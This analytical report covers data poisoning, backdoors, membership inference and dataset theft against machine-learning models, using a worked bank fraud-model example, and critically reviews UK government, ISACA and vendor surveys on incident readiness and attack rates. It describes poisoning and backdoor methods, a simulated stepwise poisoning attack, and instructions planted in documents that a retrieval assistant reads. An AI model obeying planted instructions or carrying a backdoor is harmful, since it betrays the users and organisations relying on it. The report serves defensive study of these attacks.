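# Are organisations ready for data poisoning and dataset theft? What security surveys find

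## What are data poisoning and dataset theft, and what is a response plan?

Data poisoning means deliberately adding, altering or removing data that a machine-learning model learns from, so that the model misbehaves. Dataset theft means copying, without authorisation, the data that an organisation uses to train, adapt or test a model. Both are attacks on AI, meaning that they target an AI system or its data. A criminal who writes phishing emails with a chatbot is instead using AI to attack something else. Organisations prepare for security incidents with an incident response plan, which sets out in writing who does what when someone suspects an incident.

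A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples. To produce a rule that separates fraudulent payments from honest ones, for instance, a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a large set of past cases. Anyone who can change the cases can therefore change the rule, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) points out in guidance written with American, British and New Zealand agencies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known attack of this kind, called poisoning, to 2006. It targeted a system that generated signatures for computer worms.

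### A fraud model that retrains every week

A bank that scores card payments for fraud might retrain its model every week. Each payment leaves a record of the amount, time, merchant and place. Both customers and thieves with stolen card numbers produce these records, so outsiders routinely write part of the training data. The bank then labels each record "fraud" or "legitimate". Its investigators mostly look at payments that the current model has flagged, so a fraud that nobody catches is labelled legitimate. A bribed employee at the bank, or at a firm that reviews disputes for it, could also switch labels directly.

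The labelled records sit in a database and its backups, where anyone with write permission can alter them and anyone with read permission can copy them. Once a week, a script makes another copy in a training environment and runs code that comes partly from outside the bank. The model is then used on live payments, and every approval or refusal reveals a little about it to the person using the card.

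*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) simulates an attack on a very similar system, one that checks online bank transfers instead of card payments and is retrained every week or every two weeks. The attacker has infected some customers' devices and can watch and submit transfers, but cannot edit the bank's labels. The attacker first trains a stand-in for the bank's model on other banking data, tests fraudulent transfers on it, lowering the amount until the stand-in accepts them, and then submits them to the bank. If the bank's model accepts a transfer, the bank labels it as legitimate, the next retraining makes the model slightly more likely to accept similar ones, and the attacker raises the amount.

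In a two-month simulation with six fraud-detection systems, an attacker with complete knowledge of the system went undetected and took up to a million euros from thirty victims. When the attacker had partial or no knowledge, the systems caught between 55% and 91% of the attacks, but often late, and average losses still ranged from €41,995 to €388,342, depending on the setting. The legitimate transfers came from a real Italian bank, but nearly all the frauds were synthetic, so these losses are simulated.

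Some researchers doubt that such attacks are realistic. According to *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023), the training set is generally not available online, and even many fraudsters working in parallel would struggle to inject enough transactions to sway a model that handles so many every day. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, likewise concluded that academic work tends to assume attackers have more access to training data than practitioners report. This objection is persuasive about the model as a whole but has less force against the Italian simulation. There, the model needs to err on only thirty of some 58,500 customers, and many of its inputs summarise each customer's past transactions, which the attacker is adding to. Some of the attacker's gain may come from that altered history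 and owe little to retraining. The simulation is weaker on the stand-in, because the attacker needs a set of real bank transfers to build it. Paladini and colleagues concede that these are hard to get because banks do not publish them, but a thief who had copied one bank's dataset would have them.

NIST also considers poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world, but it records cases: users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot within a day of its release in 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and someone submitted doctored ransomware samples to the malware service VirusTotal. All these systems kept learning from new input after release, as the bank's model does.

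### What a poisoner may want

Poisoning can serve three aims. The first is general degradation, which NIST calls availability poisoning and which makes the model too inaccurate overall to be of much use. The bank would then either let more fraud through or block more honest payments than its staff could review. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a review of AI in finance, describes both outcomes. It cites an experiment on insurance claims in which flipping 5% of the labels cut the share of real frauds that the model caught (its recall) from 88% to 47%. An attacker needs access to the labels to do this, which a card thief normally does not have.

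Targeted poisoning makes the model err on chosen cases while leaving its overall performance more or less unchanged. The thirty victims in the Italian simulation were such cases. An attacker might also want the model to approve every payment at a particular chain of shops. An attacker who controls the labels can simply insert a few records of the desired kind with the wrong label, and the model learns the error. Without that control, the attacker must craft records that the bank itself will label in the attacker's favour, which researchers call clean-label poisoning.

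A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. NIST's account begins with BadNets, a 2017 attack in which researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained model then misclassified any image that carried the patch. At the bank, the trigger could be a run of small purchases in a fixed order, after which the model approves whatever comes next. *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes a general way to hide such behaviour in models of transaction sequences, either by changing the model's parameters or by adding an output branch. Both versions require access to the model itself, so a supplier or an insider is a more likely culprit than a cardholder. The attacker must also act twice, first to plant the backdoor and later to present the trigger. With card payments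 the second step is easy, since anyone with a card can make the purchases.

In an evasion attack, a fraudster finds a payment that the model misjudges but does not change the model. Evasion is a more familiar concern for fraud teams than poisoning. It becomes poisoning when the bank uses the misjudged payment as training data.

### Theft of the dataset and theft of the model

A thief can copy the bank's dataset from storage by breaking in or by abusing a legitimate account. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an open project of the standards body OASIS, classes this as "data leakage" and gives the example of hackers who gain access to the medical records behind a model. The bank's records may also leak from a supplier. If the bank sends payment records to a labelling firm, a cloud host or a consultancy, each holds a copy protected by its own defences,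 and a theft of that copy will not appear in the bank's logs.

The remaining route is through the model's answers. Models tend to fit the records in their training set more closely than new records, and an attacker can use the difference to guess whether a record was in the training set. This is called membership inference. In the simplest version, the attacker computes the model's error on a record *x*, its loss *L*(*x*), and guesses that *x* was in the training set if *L*(*x*) < τ, where the threshold τ is the average loss on training examples. Membership inference does not copy any data, but membership alone can be sensitive, as in a medical study of patients with a rare disease. It can also be used in extraction, in which the attacker gets a generative model, one that produces text or images, to reproduce pieces of its training data. The bank's fraud model returns little more than a score,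 so an attacker could learn little from it this way. A language model trained on the bank's letters from customers would be a greater worry.

Model theft differs from dataset theft in that the thief copies the model's parameters, or imitates the model by training another on its answers. A stolen fraud model would let a criminal test payments in private before making them, but it would not directly provide customers' payment records. A stolen model can sometimes reveal training data, however, and NIST describes research that reconstructed training records from the parameters of simple neural networks. The two kinds of theft still require different defences. Differential privacy, for example, limits what anyone can learn about a single record from a model's output, but does not guarantee protection against theft of the model.

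### Four kinds of AI user

An organisation's exposure to these risks depends on how it uses AI. One that trains its own model, like the bank with its fraud scores, is exposed at every step from collection to use. It also has the means to respond, because it holds the records, labels and training code and can retrain the model.

Suppose the bank also buys a language model and fine-tunes it, which means training it further, on the bank's own correspondence. The bank now has that dataset to protect, and it is also exposed to any poisoning of the data used to train the original model. Developers gather much of that data from the web. Some large image datasets are only lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys an expired domain on a list can change what later downloads from that domain contain. The Australian Cyber Security Centre estimates that effective poisoning by this method costs about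 $1,000, and as little as $60 in some cases. Fine-tuning on clean data does not always undo the poisoning. NIST describes backdoors designed to survive fine-tuning of a model's last few layers. Buyers usually cannot inspect the original data, so the agencies advise them to ask for assurances, or a formal certification, that it contained nothing known to be compromised.

An organisation may instead let a model search its documents and answer from what it finds, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. If the bank's staff assistant looks up procedures this way, a person who can edit a procedure can change the assistant's advice the same day, or plant instructions in the text for the model to follow. Security writers often call this poisoning as well, although the model's parameters are unchanged. Removing the document therefore removes the fault, at least for later answers. A thief would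 copy the documents, either directly from the store or by prompting the assistant to reveal them.

The fourth kind of user only sends questions to an outside service. It has no training set to poison and relies on the provider to keep the model sound. Its data can still be exposed, because staff paste customer data into prompts, and a provider may keep the prompts or train on them. The Coalition for Secure AI makes providers responsible for the model's robustness and the security of the systems that run it, and leaves customers in control of prompts, filtering, compliance and incident detection. A sensible response plan for such a customer would mostly cover whom to call at the provider and how to work without the service for a while.

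### Stages, plans, playbooks and exercises

Security teams handle an incident in stages. During preparation, before anything goes wrong, the bank lists its models and datasets, keeps logs that investigators can use, and decides who may take the fraud model out of service. During detection, it notices a sign of trouble, perhaps a cluster of customers disputing payments that the model had scored as safe, and assesses whether this is an attack and what it affects. Containment limits the harm while the cause is still uncertain. The bank might save copies of the suspect model and data as evidence, then suspend the weekly retraining and go back to an earlier model.

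Eradication means deleting the poisoned records and closing the route they came in by. In recovery, the bank retrains the model on data it trusts, tests the result and restores the service in steps. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that the people involved then hold a review within one or two weeks of the incident's resolution and use its findings to revise their preparations. This sequence is harder to apply to attacks on data, because restoring an earlier model helps only if it was trained before the poisoned records entered the data, and no recovery procedure can take a copied dataset back from the thief.

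The plan assigns roles and authority for all this. In the coalition's sample allocation, an AI engineer takes the model offline, an incident commander is accountable for the decision, lawyers advise and communications staff are kept informed. A playbook, or runbook, contains the detailed steps for one type of incident: its signs, severity criteria, a containment checklist, technical repair procedures and pre-drafted messages. The coalition's sample library includes a playbook for poisoned training data. Exercises rehearse the response. The simplest is a discussion round a table, which the coalition recommends every quarter. More demanding exercises include drills in which engineers practise restoring a system, and simulated attacks, including data poisoning. An organisation can have any of these without the others. The bank might have a long general plan but no playbook for poisoning, and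 might never have rehearsed the loss of its fraud model. Its head of security could still truthfully tell a survey that it has an incident response plan.

### Samples and percentages

Who answers such a survey matters as much as the wording. In a probability sample, every organisation has a known chance of selection, as when a statistics office draws firms at random from a business register, and researchers can calculate how far the result is likely to be off by chance. Many commercial polls use an opt-in panel, a pool of people who have volunteered to answer surveys, because it is quick and cheap. Nobody knows how likely a given organisation is to be included in the panel, and collecting more answers does not solve the problem if the volunteers differ from everyone else. A percentage also needs a base, the group that counts as 100%. Grosse and colleagues recruited AI practitioners through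 Twitter, LinkedIn and Slack groups, which gave them a volunteer sample, though not a commercial panel. Of the 271 people who took part, 201 answered every question. If 50 people had reported some practice, that would have been 18% of those who took part, or 25% of the 201 if all 50 had finished. The base can be much smaller when a survey asks a question only of organisations that have already had an incident, and a headline that omits this condition presents a finding about a few victims as if it applied to all organisations.

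## How many organisations have a response plan for attacks on their AI systems?

Four recent surveys covered related topics, but not this exact question. Two were by the British government and two by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, security staff and privacy specialists. Their measures ranged from having any incident response plan to knowing how to switch an AI system off, and the results ranged from 76% down to 3%.

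### Incident response plans of any kind

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office commission a yearly survey of how businesses and charities deal with cyber security. For the latest edition, DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the research company Ipsos interviewed 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025, mostly by telephone. Ipsos drew the businesses at random from a commercial database (a probability sample) and weighted their answers by size, sector and region, so the results can represent UK businesses generally, except sole traders and firms with no IT or online presence, which Ipsos left out.

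Among businesses, 25% had a formal incident response plan, as did 19% of charities. The share rose with size, from 21% of micro businesses (fewer than ten employees) to 57% of medium ones (50 to 249) and 76% of large ones (250 or more). About 81% of UK employers are micro businesses, so the overall business figure mostly describes very small firms, which are unlikely to train their own models. The 76% figure is a better guide for an organisation like the bank in the previous section, but only 155 large businesses took part, so it has a margin of error of about seven points either way.

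The result also depends on what counts as a plan, since many businesses had parts of one. Some 39% had assigned incident roles or responsibilities to particular people, 34% had written guidance on whom to notify, and 32% had guidance on when to report an incident to outsiders. DSIT also uses a looser test, which counts a business as prepared if it has a formal plan or at least three supporting measures such as these. On that test, 32% of all businesses and 83% of large ones were prepared. The response measures had not changed meaningfully since the previous year.

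Some businesses without a plan could still get help. Nearly half (48%) had an outside cyber security provider, and 47% had some insurance against cyber incidents. In follow-up interviews, organisations that thought insurance worth the money often valued the insurer's advice as well as the financial cover. DSIT did not ask whether these providers or insurers would know what to do about a poisoned model.

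A plan can also cover only the data and systems an organisation knows it has. Only 29% of businesses, though 70% of large ones, kept a written list of their most critical data, systems or assets. If the bank's fraud model and its training records are missing from that list, responders may not think to check them.

### Security practices for AI

DSIT added two questions on AI to the 2025/2026 survey. Interviewers first asked every business which of several statements best described its use of AI tools "at any level and for any task". The question covered products such as ChatGPT as well as systems a business was developing itself. Of the businesses asked, 21% had adopted AI tools, 4% were adopting them and 6% were actively considering it. Another 19% thought they might adopt AI at some point but had no active plans to, and 45% saw it as irrelevant to their organisation.

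The businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI, 31% of the total, then answered a second question about whether they had "specific cyber security practices or processes in place" to manage the risks from using AI. Of this group, 24% said yes, and 31% had no such practices and no plans to introduce any in the next 12 months. DSIT's report describes a further 38% as planning to introduce them within that time, but the option these businesses chose in the questionnaire, published in a technical annex, was only that they "may implement these". The remaining 7% or so presumably did not know.

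Multiplying the two shares (0.31 × 0.24 = 0.074) puts the AI figure on the same base as the response plans. About 7% of all UK businesses, or roughly 105,000 out of 1.42 million employers, had some security practice for AI. The figure for charities is also about 7% (0.25 × 0.27). DSIT gives a margin of error of 1.6 points either way for a result of 10% among all businesses, so the true figure for businesses is probably between 6% and 9%.

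Most of the other 93% have no AI to protect, so it would be unfair to call them all unprepared. The 24% has the same problem to a lesser extent, because it includes businesses that were only considering AI and had nothing yet to secure. A figure for adopters alone would be fairer, but DSIT's report does not give one. At most about 35% of adopters had practices (7.4 out of every 21), and that assumes every business that said yes had already adopted AI. At least 65% of adopters therefore had none or did not know of any.

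DSIT breaks down AI adoption by size but does not do the same for security practices. It found that 39% of medium businesses and 45% of large ones had adopted AI tools. The report also does not give the share of AI users with a general response plan, but the totals for large businesses imply a minimum. If 76% have a plan and 45% have adopted AI, at least 21% must have both (76 + 45 − 100), which is nearly half of the large adopters. The true share is probably a good deal higher, because the minimum assumes that every large business without a plan has adopted AI. For medium businesses, the two totals add up to less than 100%, so the same calculation gives no minimum.

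The phrase "risks from the use of AI" is broad, and a business could say yes without having thought about an attack on a model. Ipsos held 44 longer interviews in October and November 2025, and nobody whom DSIT quotes on AI mentions such an attack. In DSIT's account, the interviewees mainly discuss AI as a tool that might leak their data or help criminals write better phishing emails. One charity had chosen a product it believed would keep its data in-house. A small utilities or production firm used AI only for a "very restricted" chatbot on its website.

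### What the practices were

Two years earlier, IFF Research interviewed 350 businesses by telephone for DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024). The interviews ran from 10 January to 13 February 2024 and covered businesses that were using AI or planned to, in sectors where IFF Research expected AI use to be high or an attack to cause serious damage. Of the 239 already using AI, 40% said they had specific security practices for it, 47% said they did not and 13% were unsure. Half of the 111 still planning to use AI expected to have such practices once they started.

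IFF then asked the businesses that had or intended to have practices what these were. The most common answer was "firewalls for AI" (27%), followed by keeping personal data from third parties (19%). Others mentioned passwords, usage policies, an outside provider, insurance or staff training, and 29% could not say what their practices were or would be. The published list of answers does not include a response plan.

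IFF's full questionnaire, which DSIT reprinted in a technical report, has no question on response plans either. The nearest item is a business continuity plan that covers cyber security, which 67% of the businesses had. A continuity plan sets out how to keep trading through a disruption, but it may not include instructions for investigating an attack.

DSIT reports that 14% of the businesses without AI-specific practices, or not intending to have any, "had not considered it" or did not know enough about it. That group contained about 140 of the 350 businesses surveyed, so the figure represents about 20 businesses, not 14% of the whole sample. A further 10% of the group said that their general security practices already covered AI. These businesses would answer no to a question about AI-specific practices, but might still handle an attack on their models reasonably well.

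The figures of 40% in early 2024 and 24% in late 2025 are not evidence of a decline, because the first covers only current AI users and the second includes businesses that were still considering AI. The samples also differ. Medium and large businesses made up 30% of IFF's sample, against about 3% of UK employers, and DSIT warns that the results do not represent businesses as a whole. The businesses in the 2024 survey were also unusually careful about security. In the past year, 59% had carried out a cyber risk assessment, which DSIT compares with 29% in its Breaches Survey of 2023. If anything, a sample like this would overstate how well AI users prepare.

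The 2024 survey breaks down its results by how businesses acquired AI. Of those that had bought it off the shelf, 31% had security practices for it. The share was 63% among those that had paid an outside firm to develop it, though there were only 35 businesses in this group. Businesses that had developed AI in-house were no more likely than average to have such practices. This is worrying because organisations that train their own models are exposed at every step.

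### Playbooks and exercises for AI incidents

ISACA, which also offers training and credentials in AI security, asked more directly about incident response. According to Infosecurity Magazine, ISACA's 2026 *State of Cyber* report found that only 3% of organisations had mature, formal runbooks for AI-specific incidents. Another 30% had not begun to address how they would respond, and 71% had not run any AI incident response exercises.

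The 3% is the lowest figure in any of the four surveys, largely because of the words "mature" and "formal". About two-thirds of organisations were between having a mature runbook and not having started one, or did not know where they stood. Some of them may have a draft that would work quite well in an emergency. It would therefore be wrong to say that 97% of organisations have no playbook for AI incidents.

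At most 29% of organisations had held an exercise, and this figure is easier to interpret because a team has either held one or not. ISACA's respondents were also more involved with AI systems than a typical manager would be, as 54% said that they or their team had helped to develop, onboard or implement them. Security teams also use AI themselves. In 37% of organisations it automates threat detection and response, so an attack on one of those models could disable part of the response.

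It is not clear which countries the three response figures cover. Infosecurity Magazine attributes other results from the report, such as the number of attacks respondents expect, to European IT and cyber security professionals, but it gives no region for the figures on runbooks and exercises. It also gives no sample size or fieldwork dates for the report. Until someone checks ISACA's full report, it is safest to attribute the figures to "ISACA's respondents" and not to call them European or global.

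The term "AI incident" also covers more than attacks on AI. The magazine lists the scenarios the exercises would cover: sensitive data exposed through AI systems; phishing, fraud and social engineering carried out with AI; and misuse of generative AI by employees or insiders. Only the data exposure comes close to an attack on an AI system, and it could also happen by accident. A company that had rehearsed its response to a faked phone call from the chief executive could truthfully report an AI exercise. So the share of companies that have rehearsed an attack on their own models is probably well below 29%.

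### The ability to halt a system

ISACA's AI Pulse Poll (2026) drew responses from more than 3,400 professionals worldwide in IT audit, governance, cyber security, privacy and emerging technology. ISACA's announcement gives no fieldwork dates. Of the respondents, 56% did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system because of a security incident, and 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. In a separate commentary on the poll, ISACA reports that only 12% had a documented process and tested it regularly.

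Respondents reported what they knew, which may differ from what their organisations can do. A privacy officer, for example, may not know that the engineers could take a model offline in minutes. If the 12% and the 39% come from the same question, as the wording suggests, 61% of respondents knew the position in their organisation, and about a fifth of those (12 out of 61) had a documented and regularly tested process. The rest of the 61% had either a process that they did not test regularly or no process. ISACA's two summaries do not separate these groups, so the share with any documented process could be anywhere from 12% to 61% of respondents, excluding processes that respondents had not heard of.

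Not knowing can still lead to losses. At the bank, an analyst working at a weekend may be the first to notice that the fraud model is approving strange payments. If the analyst does not know who can suspend the model, the losses continue until someone who knows returns to work. ISACA similarly argues in its commentary that an organisation needs to know who can halt an AI process, under what conditions and how quickly.

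Written policies are more common than tested procedures. In the same poll, 38% of organisations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% in 2025, and another 30% had a limited one. Such a policy may cover how staff can use AI without explaining how to shut a model down.

Being able to halt a system matters more for poisoning than for theft. Halting a poisoned model limits the damage, but once someone has copied a dataset, a halt can at most prevent further leaks through the model's answers.

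### The figures side by side

The table below gives each result as the share of organisations or respondents that had the thing in question.

| What was asked | Result | Who answered, and when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any formal incident response plan | 25% (large businesses: 76%) | 2,112 UK businesses, August to December 2025 | DSIT |
| AI security practices | 24% | The 31% of those businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI | DSIT |
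| AI security practices | 40% | 239 UK businesses using AI, January to February 2024; not representative | DSIT |
| An AI playbook, "mature" and "formal" | 3% | ISACA's respondents, 2026 report; countries, number and dates not given | Infosecurity Magazine |
| An AI incident exercise | At most 29% | As for the playbook | Infosecurity Magazine |
| The ability to halt a system: a documented and regularly tested shutdown process | 12% | More than 3,400 professionals worldwide, 2026 poll; dates not given | ISACA |
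| The ability to halt a system: knowing how long it would take | At most 44% | As for the shutdown process | ISACA |

Averaging these results would be misleading because they cover different kinds of preparation. The mean of one figure for each kind (25%, 24%, 3%, 29% and 12%) is about 19%, which does not describe any group of organisations. If the bank had a general response plan and a firewall in front of its models, but only a draft AI playbook and no exercise or tested shutdown, it would count as prepared in DSIT's figures and as unprepared on every ISACA measure except, perhaps, knowing how long it would take to halt an AI system. A small start-up might show the reverse pattern, with no written plan but an engineer who can take the model offline at once.

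The surveys also count different things. DSIT counts businesses, so a shop with three employees counts as much as a bank. ISACA's AI poll counts individual professionals, several of whom may work for the same employer, and a large employer is likely to have more of them. Multiplying figures from different surveys is no more valid than averaging them. DSIT's 31% could be multiplied by its 24% because the 24% is a share of the businesses in the 31%, but ISACA's 3% is not a share of any group in the DSIT survey.

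A business with a response plan written specifically for attacks on AI would presumably count it among its security practices for AI. If so, the UK figures imply that no more than about 7% of UK businesses, and no more than about 35% of those that had adopted AI, had such a plan in late 2025. The true figures are probably much lower, because the practices businesses described in 2024 were mostly firewalls and rules about sharing data. These limits do not apply to businesses that deal with AI in their general plan, since they may have said no to a question about specific practices.

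### Plans for poisoning or dataset theft

None of the four surveys reports how many organisations have a plan for dealing with poisoned training data or a stolen dataset, and no other known survey does. Any percentage quoted for data poisoning plans is probably a figure for plans covering AI incidents in general.

The limited evidence in the surveys suggests that few respondents had poisoning in mind. Infosecurity Magazine does not mention it among the scenarios it lists for AI exercises, although the list gives only examples and some teams may have rehearsed it. Nor is it among the five AI risks that respondents to ISACA's AI Pulse Poll named most often, which were misinformation, privacy violations, social engineering, loss of intellectual property and job displacement. A stolen dataset could come under privacy violations (74%) or loss of intellectual property (58%). In the 2024 survey,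 IFF asked all 350 businesses what security features they expected AI companies to build into their products. Only 2% mentioned legal and reliable data sources, the reported answer closest to poisoning, and 39% expected nothing specific.

DSIT's Breaches Survey could not easily distinguish data poisoning from dataset theft even if businesses reported them. Interviewers ask businesses that have had a breach whether personal or organisational data was "altered, destroyed or taken", which counts as a single outcome. In a follow-up question added in 2025/2026, they ask what kind of data it was. The options include customers' personal data, transaction data and intellectual property, but not data used to train a model. A bank whose fraud labels were changed could therefore give the same answers as a bank whose payment records were copied.

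Without a better measure, the share of organisations with a general response plan is a reasonable rough guide to readiness for dataset theft. Copying a training set out of a database is much like any other data breach, and the first steps, such as cutting off the intruder and notifying the right people, are similar. The share is a poorer guide when a supplier holds the stolen copy, since only 15% of businesses, and 48% of large ones, had formally reviewed the cyber risks posed by their immediate suppliers. It is of very little use for poisoning, because restoring the latest backup may bring back the poisoned records.

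To measure readiness for poisoning properly, researchers would first have to find enough organisations that train or adapt their own models, which would be difficult. In 2024 IFF called 10,924 businesses and completed 350 interviews, only about 20 of them with businesses that had developed machine-learning systems in-house.

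## How many organisations say they have been attacked, and how far can the answers be trusted?

Depending on the survey, between about 1% and 26% of respondents report that someone poisoned their organisation's training data, and between about 30% and 89% report an "AI incident". Neither range is a usable estimate of how often attacks on AI happen. Many of the surveys combine attacks on AI with accidents or with attacks that used AI, and hardly any ask respondents to describe what happened.

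### Reports of data poisoning

The 26% comes from a survey commissioned by IO, a company that sells software for managing security and compliance. The polling firm Censuswide questioned 3,001 cyber and information security managers in the UK and the US between 23 July and 7 August 2025, and just over a quarter said their organisation had suffered a data poisoning attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* points out that people had until then thought of such attacks as more theoretical than widespread.

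Other answers from the same managers make the figure hard to believe. In Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI*, 29% reported a malware infection and 27% a cloud breach, so poisoning would be almost as common as malware. Malware can infect any computer, but poisoning can only affect organisations that train or adapt a model, or let one search their documents. Few of the British businesses surveyed in 2024 had developed machine-learning systems in-house. IO's respondents probably work for larger employers, and some may have counted tampering with documents that a chatbot searches. Even so, a rate of 26% would mean attackers had reached a large share of the organisations with anything to poison.

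IO has not updated the figure. The first chapter of its next edition, *Business Confidence in Surviving a Major Cyber-Attack Plunges* (2026), came out on 4 November. It covers confidence and response planning and gives no rate for poisoning.

The 1% comes from researchers who asked for details. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people who work with AI and asked whether they had ever encountered a "circumvention" of their AI-based workflows, products or systems. Twenty-four of them (17.3%) had. The researchers then asked these 24 to describe what happened:

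- Five described attacks on machine learning, of which three were evasion and two were poisoning. Two of the three people who reported evasion, both working on self-driving vehicles, doubted that anyone had done it on purpose.
- Six described data breaches. The researchers assumed that these had nothing to do with machine learning but could not be sure. One answer mentioned someone "acquiring the data for training AI systems", which may well have been dataset theft.
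- Four described ordinary attacks, such as criminals using the organisation's computers to mine cryptocurrency.
- Nine wrote nothing, or too little to classify.

The two poisonings reported among 139 people amount to 1.4%. One description was vague. In the other, a partner company's employees, who labelled the training data, felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work. A bribed dispute reviewer could attack the bank's fraud model by the same route.

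Fewer than a quarter of the 24 practitioners described an attack on their AI, so it would be misleading to report that 17% of practitioners have seen one. IO's figure might also shrink if respondents were asked for descriptions, but it would be wrong to reduce it by the same proportion, because IO reported on poisoning by name and Grosse and colleagues asked a much broader question.

Their survey also includes a false alarm. One participant had seen "something kind of like a poisoning attack" when a flood of samples from one malware family made a new model worse than the previous one, but the cause was a badly configured filter. A manager who knew only that the model had got worse after taking in malicious files could have reported an attack in good faith.

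### What counts as an AI incident

The highest figure, 89%, comes from a benchmark report by CYGNVS and Marsh Risk, based on more than 9,500 survey responses from 21 industries in Asia, Europe and North America. SC Media's *Organizations unprepared for AI incidents despite widespread adoption* lists categories of incident that include data leakage, failures of an AI system's guardrails, and "rogue" agents or autonomous systems that pursue unintended objectives. Several of these can happen without an attacker. Only about 80% of the organisations used generative AI, so some of the 89% must have counted incidents involving another kind of AI or somebody else's AI.

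Other sponsors asked about incidents that someone had noticed or looked into. WitnessAI (2026), a security company, found that 86% of senior executives had "investigated" an AI-related security or operational incident in the past year. An afternoon's outage of the bank's staff assistant would count if an engineer had traced it to a billing error. In an IBM-commissioned survey of 3,221 executives at large organisations in Europe and the Gulf, 80% said that an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leadership. IBM's description covers wrong decisions by AI and agent failures as well as security breaches. Market Business News' *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* rightly warns against reading the 80% as the share of businesses that suffered a data breach.

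The security company Check Point reports a lower rate, 54% of 1,042 cyber security and IT professionals, but its definition is no closer to poisoning. IT Brew's *54% of cybersecurity and IT pros faced ‘AI-related security incident’* lists the three categories: unauthorised use of AI by staff, or shadow AI (41%); AI-generated content used in an attack, such as phishing or deepfakes (37%); and sensitive data leaked to or through AI services (32%). Only the last could include an attack on an AI system, and it would also cover an employee pasting a customer list into a chatbot.

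The reported rate is lower for major incidents. The company Sprinto reports that nearly one in three organisations had a major AI-related security incident in the past year. The affected organisations named shadow AI, data poisoning and model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model). Business Today gives no separate rate for any of them, so it is unclear from this figure whether poisoning was common or rare.

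Some surveys cover two years instead of one, which raises the rate. *Cybersecurity's new AI baseline* (2026), by the consultancy Cognizant, found that 83% of 201 American security leaders had experienced an AI-related incident in 24 months. Kroll (2026), a risk adviser, found that 76% of organisations had an incident involving AI applications or models, also over two years. The defence and security company Thales instead asked about targeting, which presumably includes unsuccessful attempts. Biometric Update's *Thales warns AI ecosystems could become new insider threat without stronger governance* reports that 61% of respondents say attackers have targeted their AI applications, mainly to get at sensitive data.

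The data security company Kiteworks found that almost two-thirds of organisations that had deployed AI had experienced an AI-related incident. The rate falls to roughly 42% when all respondents are counted, because Smart Industry's *Survey* reports that 64% of them had deployed AI.

HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI models, published one of the earliest of these figures in March 2024, when it announced that 77% of companies had identified breaches to their AI in the past year (HiddenLayer, 2024). It had surveyed 150 IT security and data science leaders, whose companies had an average of 1,689 models in production, so they were hardly typical. The latest edition, HiddenLayer (2026), surveyed 250 leaders, and its announcement gives no overall breach rate. Respondents most often named malware hidden in public model and code repositories as the source of breaches (35%). Such malware can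 arrive inside a model file and attack the computer that opens it, even if nobody has tampered with the training data.

The table shows how few of the rates concern attacks on training data.

| Sponsor or researchers | Rate | What respondents reported | Could it happen without an attack on AI? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 1.4% | A case they described as poisoning | Unlikely | Grosse and colleagues |
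| IO | 26% | A data poisoning attack | Only by mistake | Infosecurity Magazine |
| Sprinto | Nearly one in three | A major AI-related security incident, past year | Yes | Business Today |
| Kiteworks | About 42% (calculated) | An AI-related incident, past year | Yes | Smart Industry |
| Check Point | 54% | An AI-related security incident | Yes | IT Brew |
| Thales | 61% | Attackers targeting AI applications | No, but the attack may have failed | Biometric Update |
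| Kroll | 76% | An incident involving AI applications or models, past two years | Probably | Kroll |
| HiddenLayer | 77% | A breach of the company's AI, 2024 report | Unclear | HiddenLayer |
| IBM | 80% | An AI-related incident that reached senior leaders, past year | Yes | Market Business News |
| Cognizant | 83% | An AI-related incident, past two years | Yes | Cognizant |
| WitnessAI | 86% | A security or operational incident they investigated, past year | Yes | WitnessAI |
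| CYGNVS and Marsh | 89% | An AI incident | Yes | SC Media |

### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

Several widely reported figures concern criminals who use AI, but readers can easily mistake them for figures about attacks on AI. Onapsis, a security company, studied AI and enterprise resource planning, the software companies use to run finances, purchasing and stock. It found that 68.6% of respondents were only "somewhat" or "not very" confident that their defences could detect an "AI-based attack". Security Magazine's *Majority of Organizations Unsure if They Could Detect AI Attack* (2026) shortens the phrase to "AI attack", which could equally mean an attack on a model.

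The rest of the study suggests that Onapsis meant attacks carried out with AI. Its 22% figure for past incidents refers to cases in which "bad actors used AI" to exploit critical business platforms. A company might be good at spotting AI-written malware but have no way to check its training data, so the 68.6% is not evidence about poisoning. The figure also combines people who were fairly confident with people who were not.

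According to Smart Industry, IBM's 2026 study of data breaches found that AI-enabled attacks accounted for 25% of malicious breaches worldwide. This figure could also mislead readers, because it is close to IO's 26% but measures something different. It is a share of breaches, not of organisations, and it covers attacks in which AI was the attacker's tool. IBM separately found that attackers also target AI, often through compromised connections between systems or badly configured cloud services.

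Cognizant separated attacks that use AI from attacks on AI. Security leaders worried more about attacks that use AI but reported more incidents of attacks on AI. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. Only 38% named it as a top concern, yet 93% reported experiencing it. Context poisoning corrupts the material a model consults when it answers, and 26% named it as a top concern while 92% reported experiencing it.

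However, these rates cannot be shares of all 201 respondents, because only 83% had experienced any AI-related incident. They may be shares of those who had an incident, or of a smaller group that Cognizant does not identify. If they are shares of everyone who had an incident, 93% would be about 77% of the whole sample. Cognizant also places data poisoning among the threats with the highest incident rates, but it is equally unclear which respondents that rate covers.

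### Sponsors, panels and respondents who cannot know

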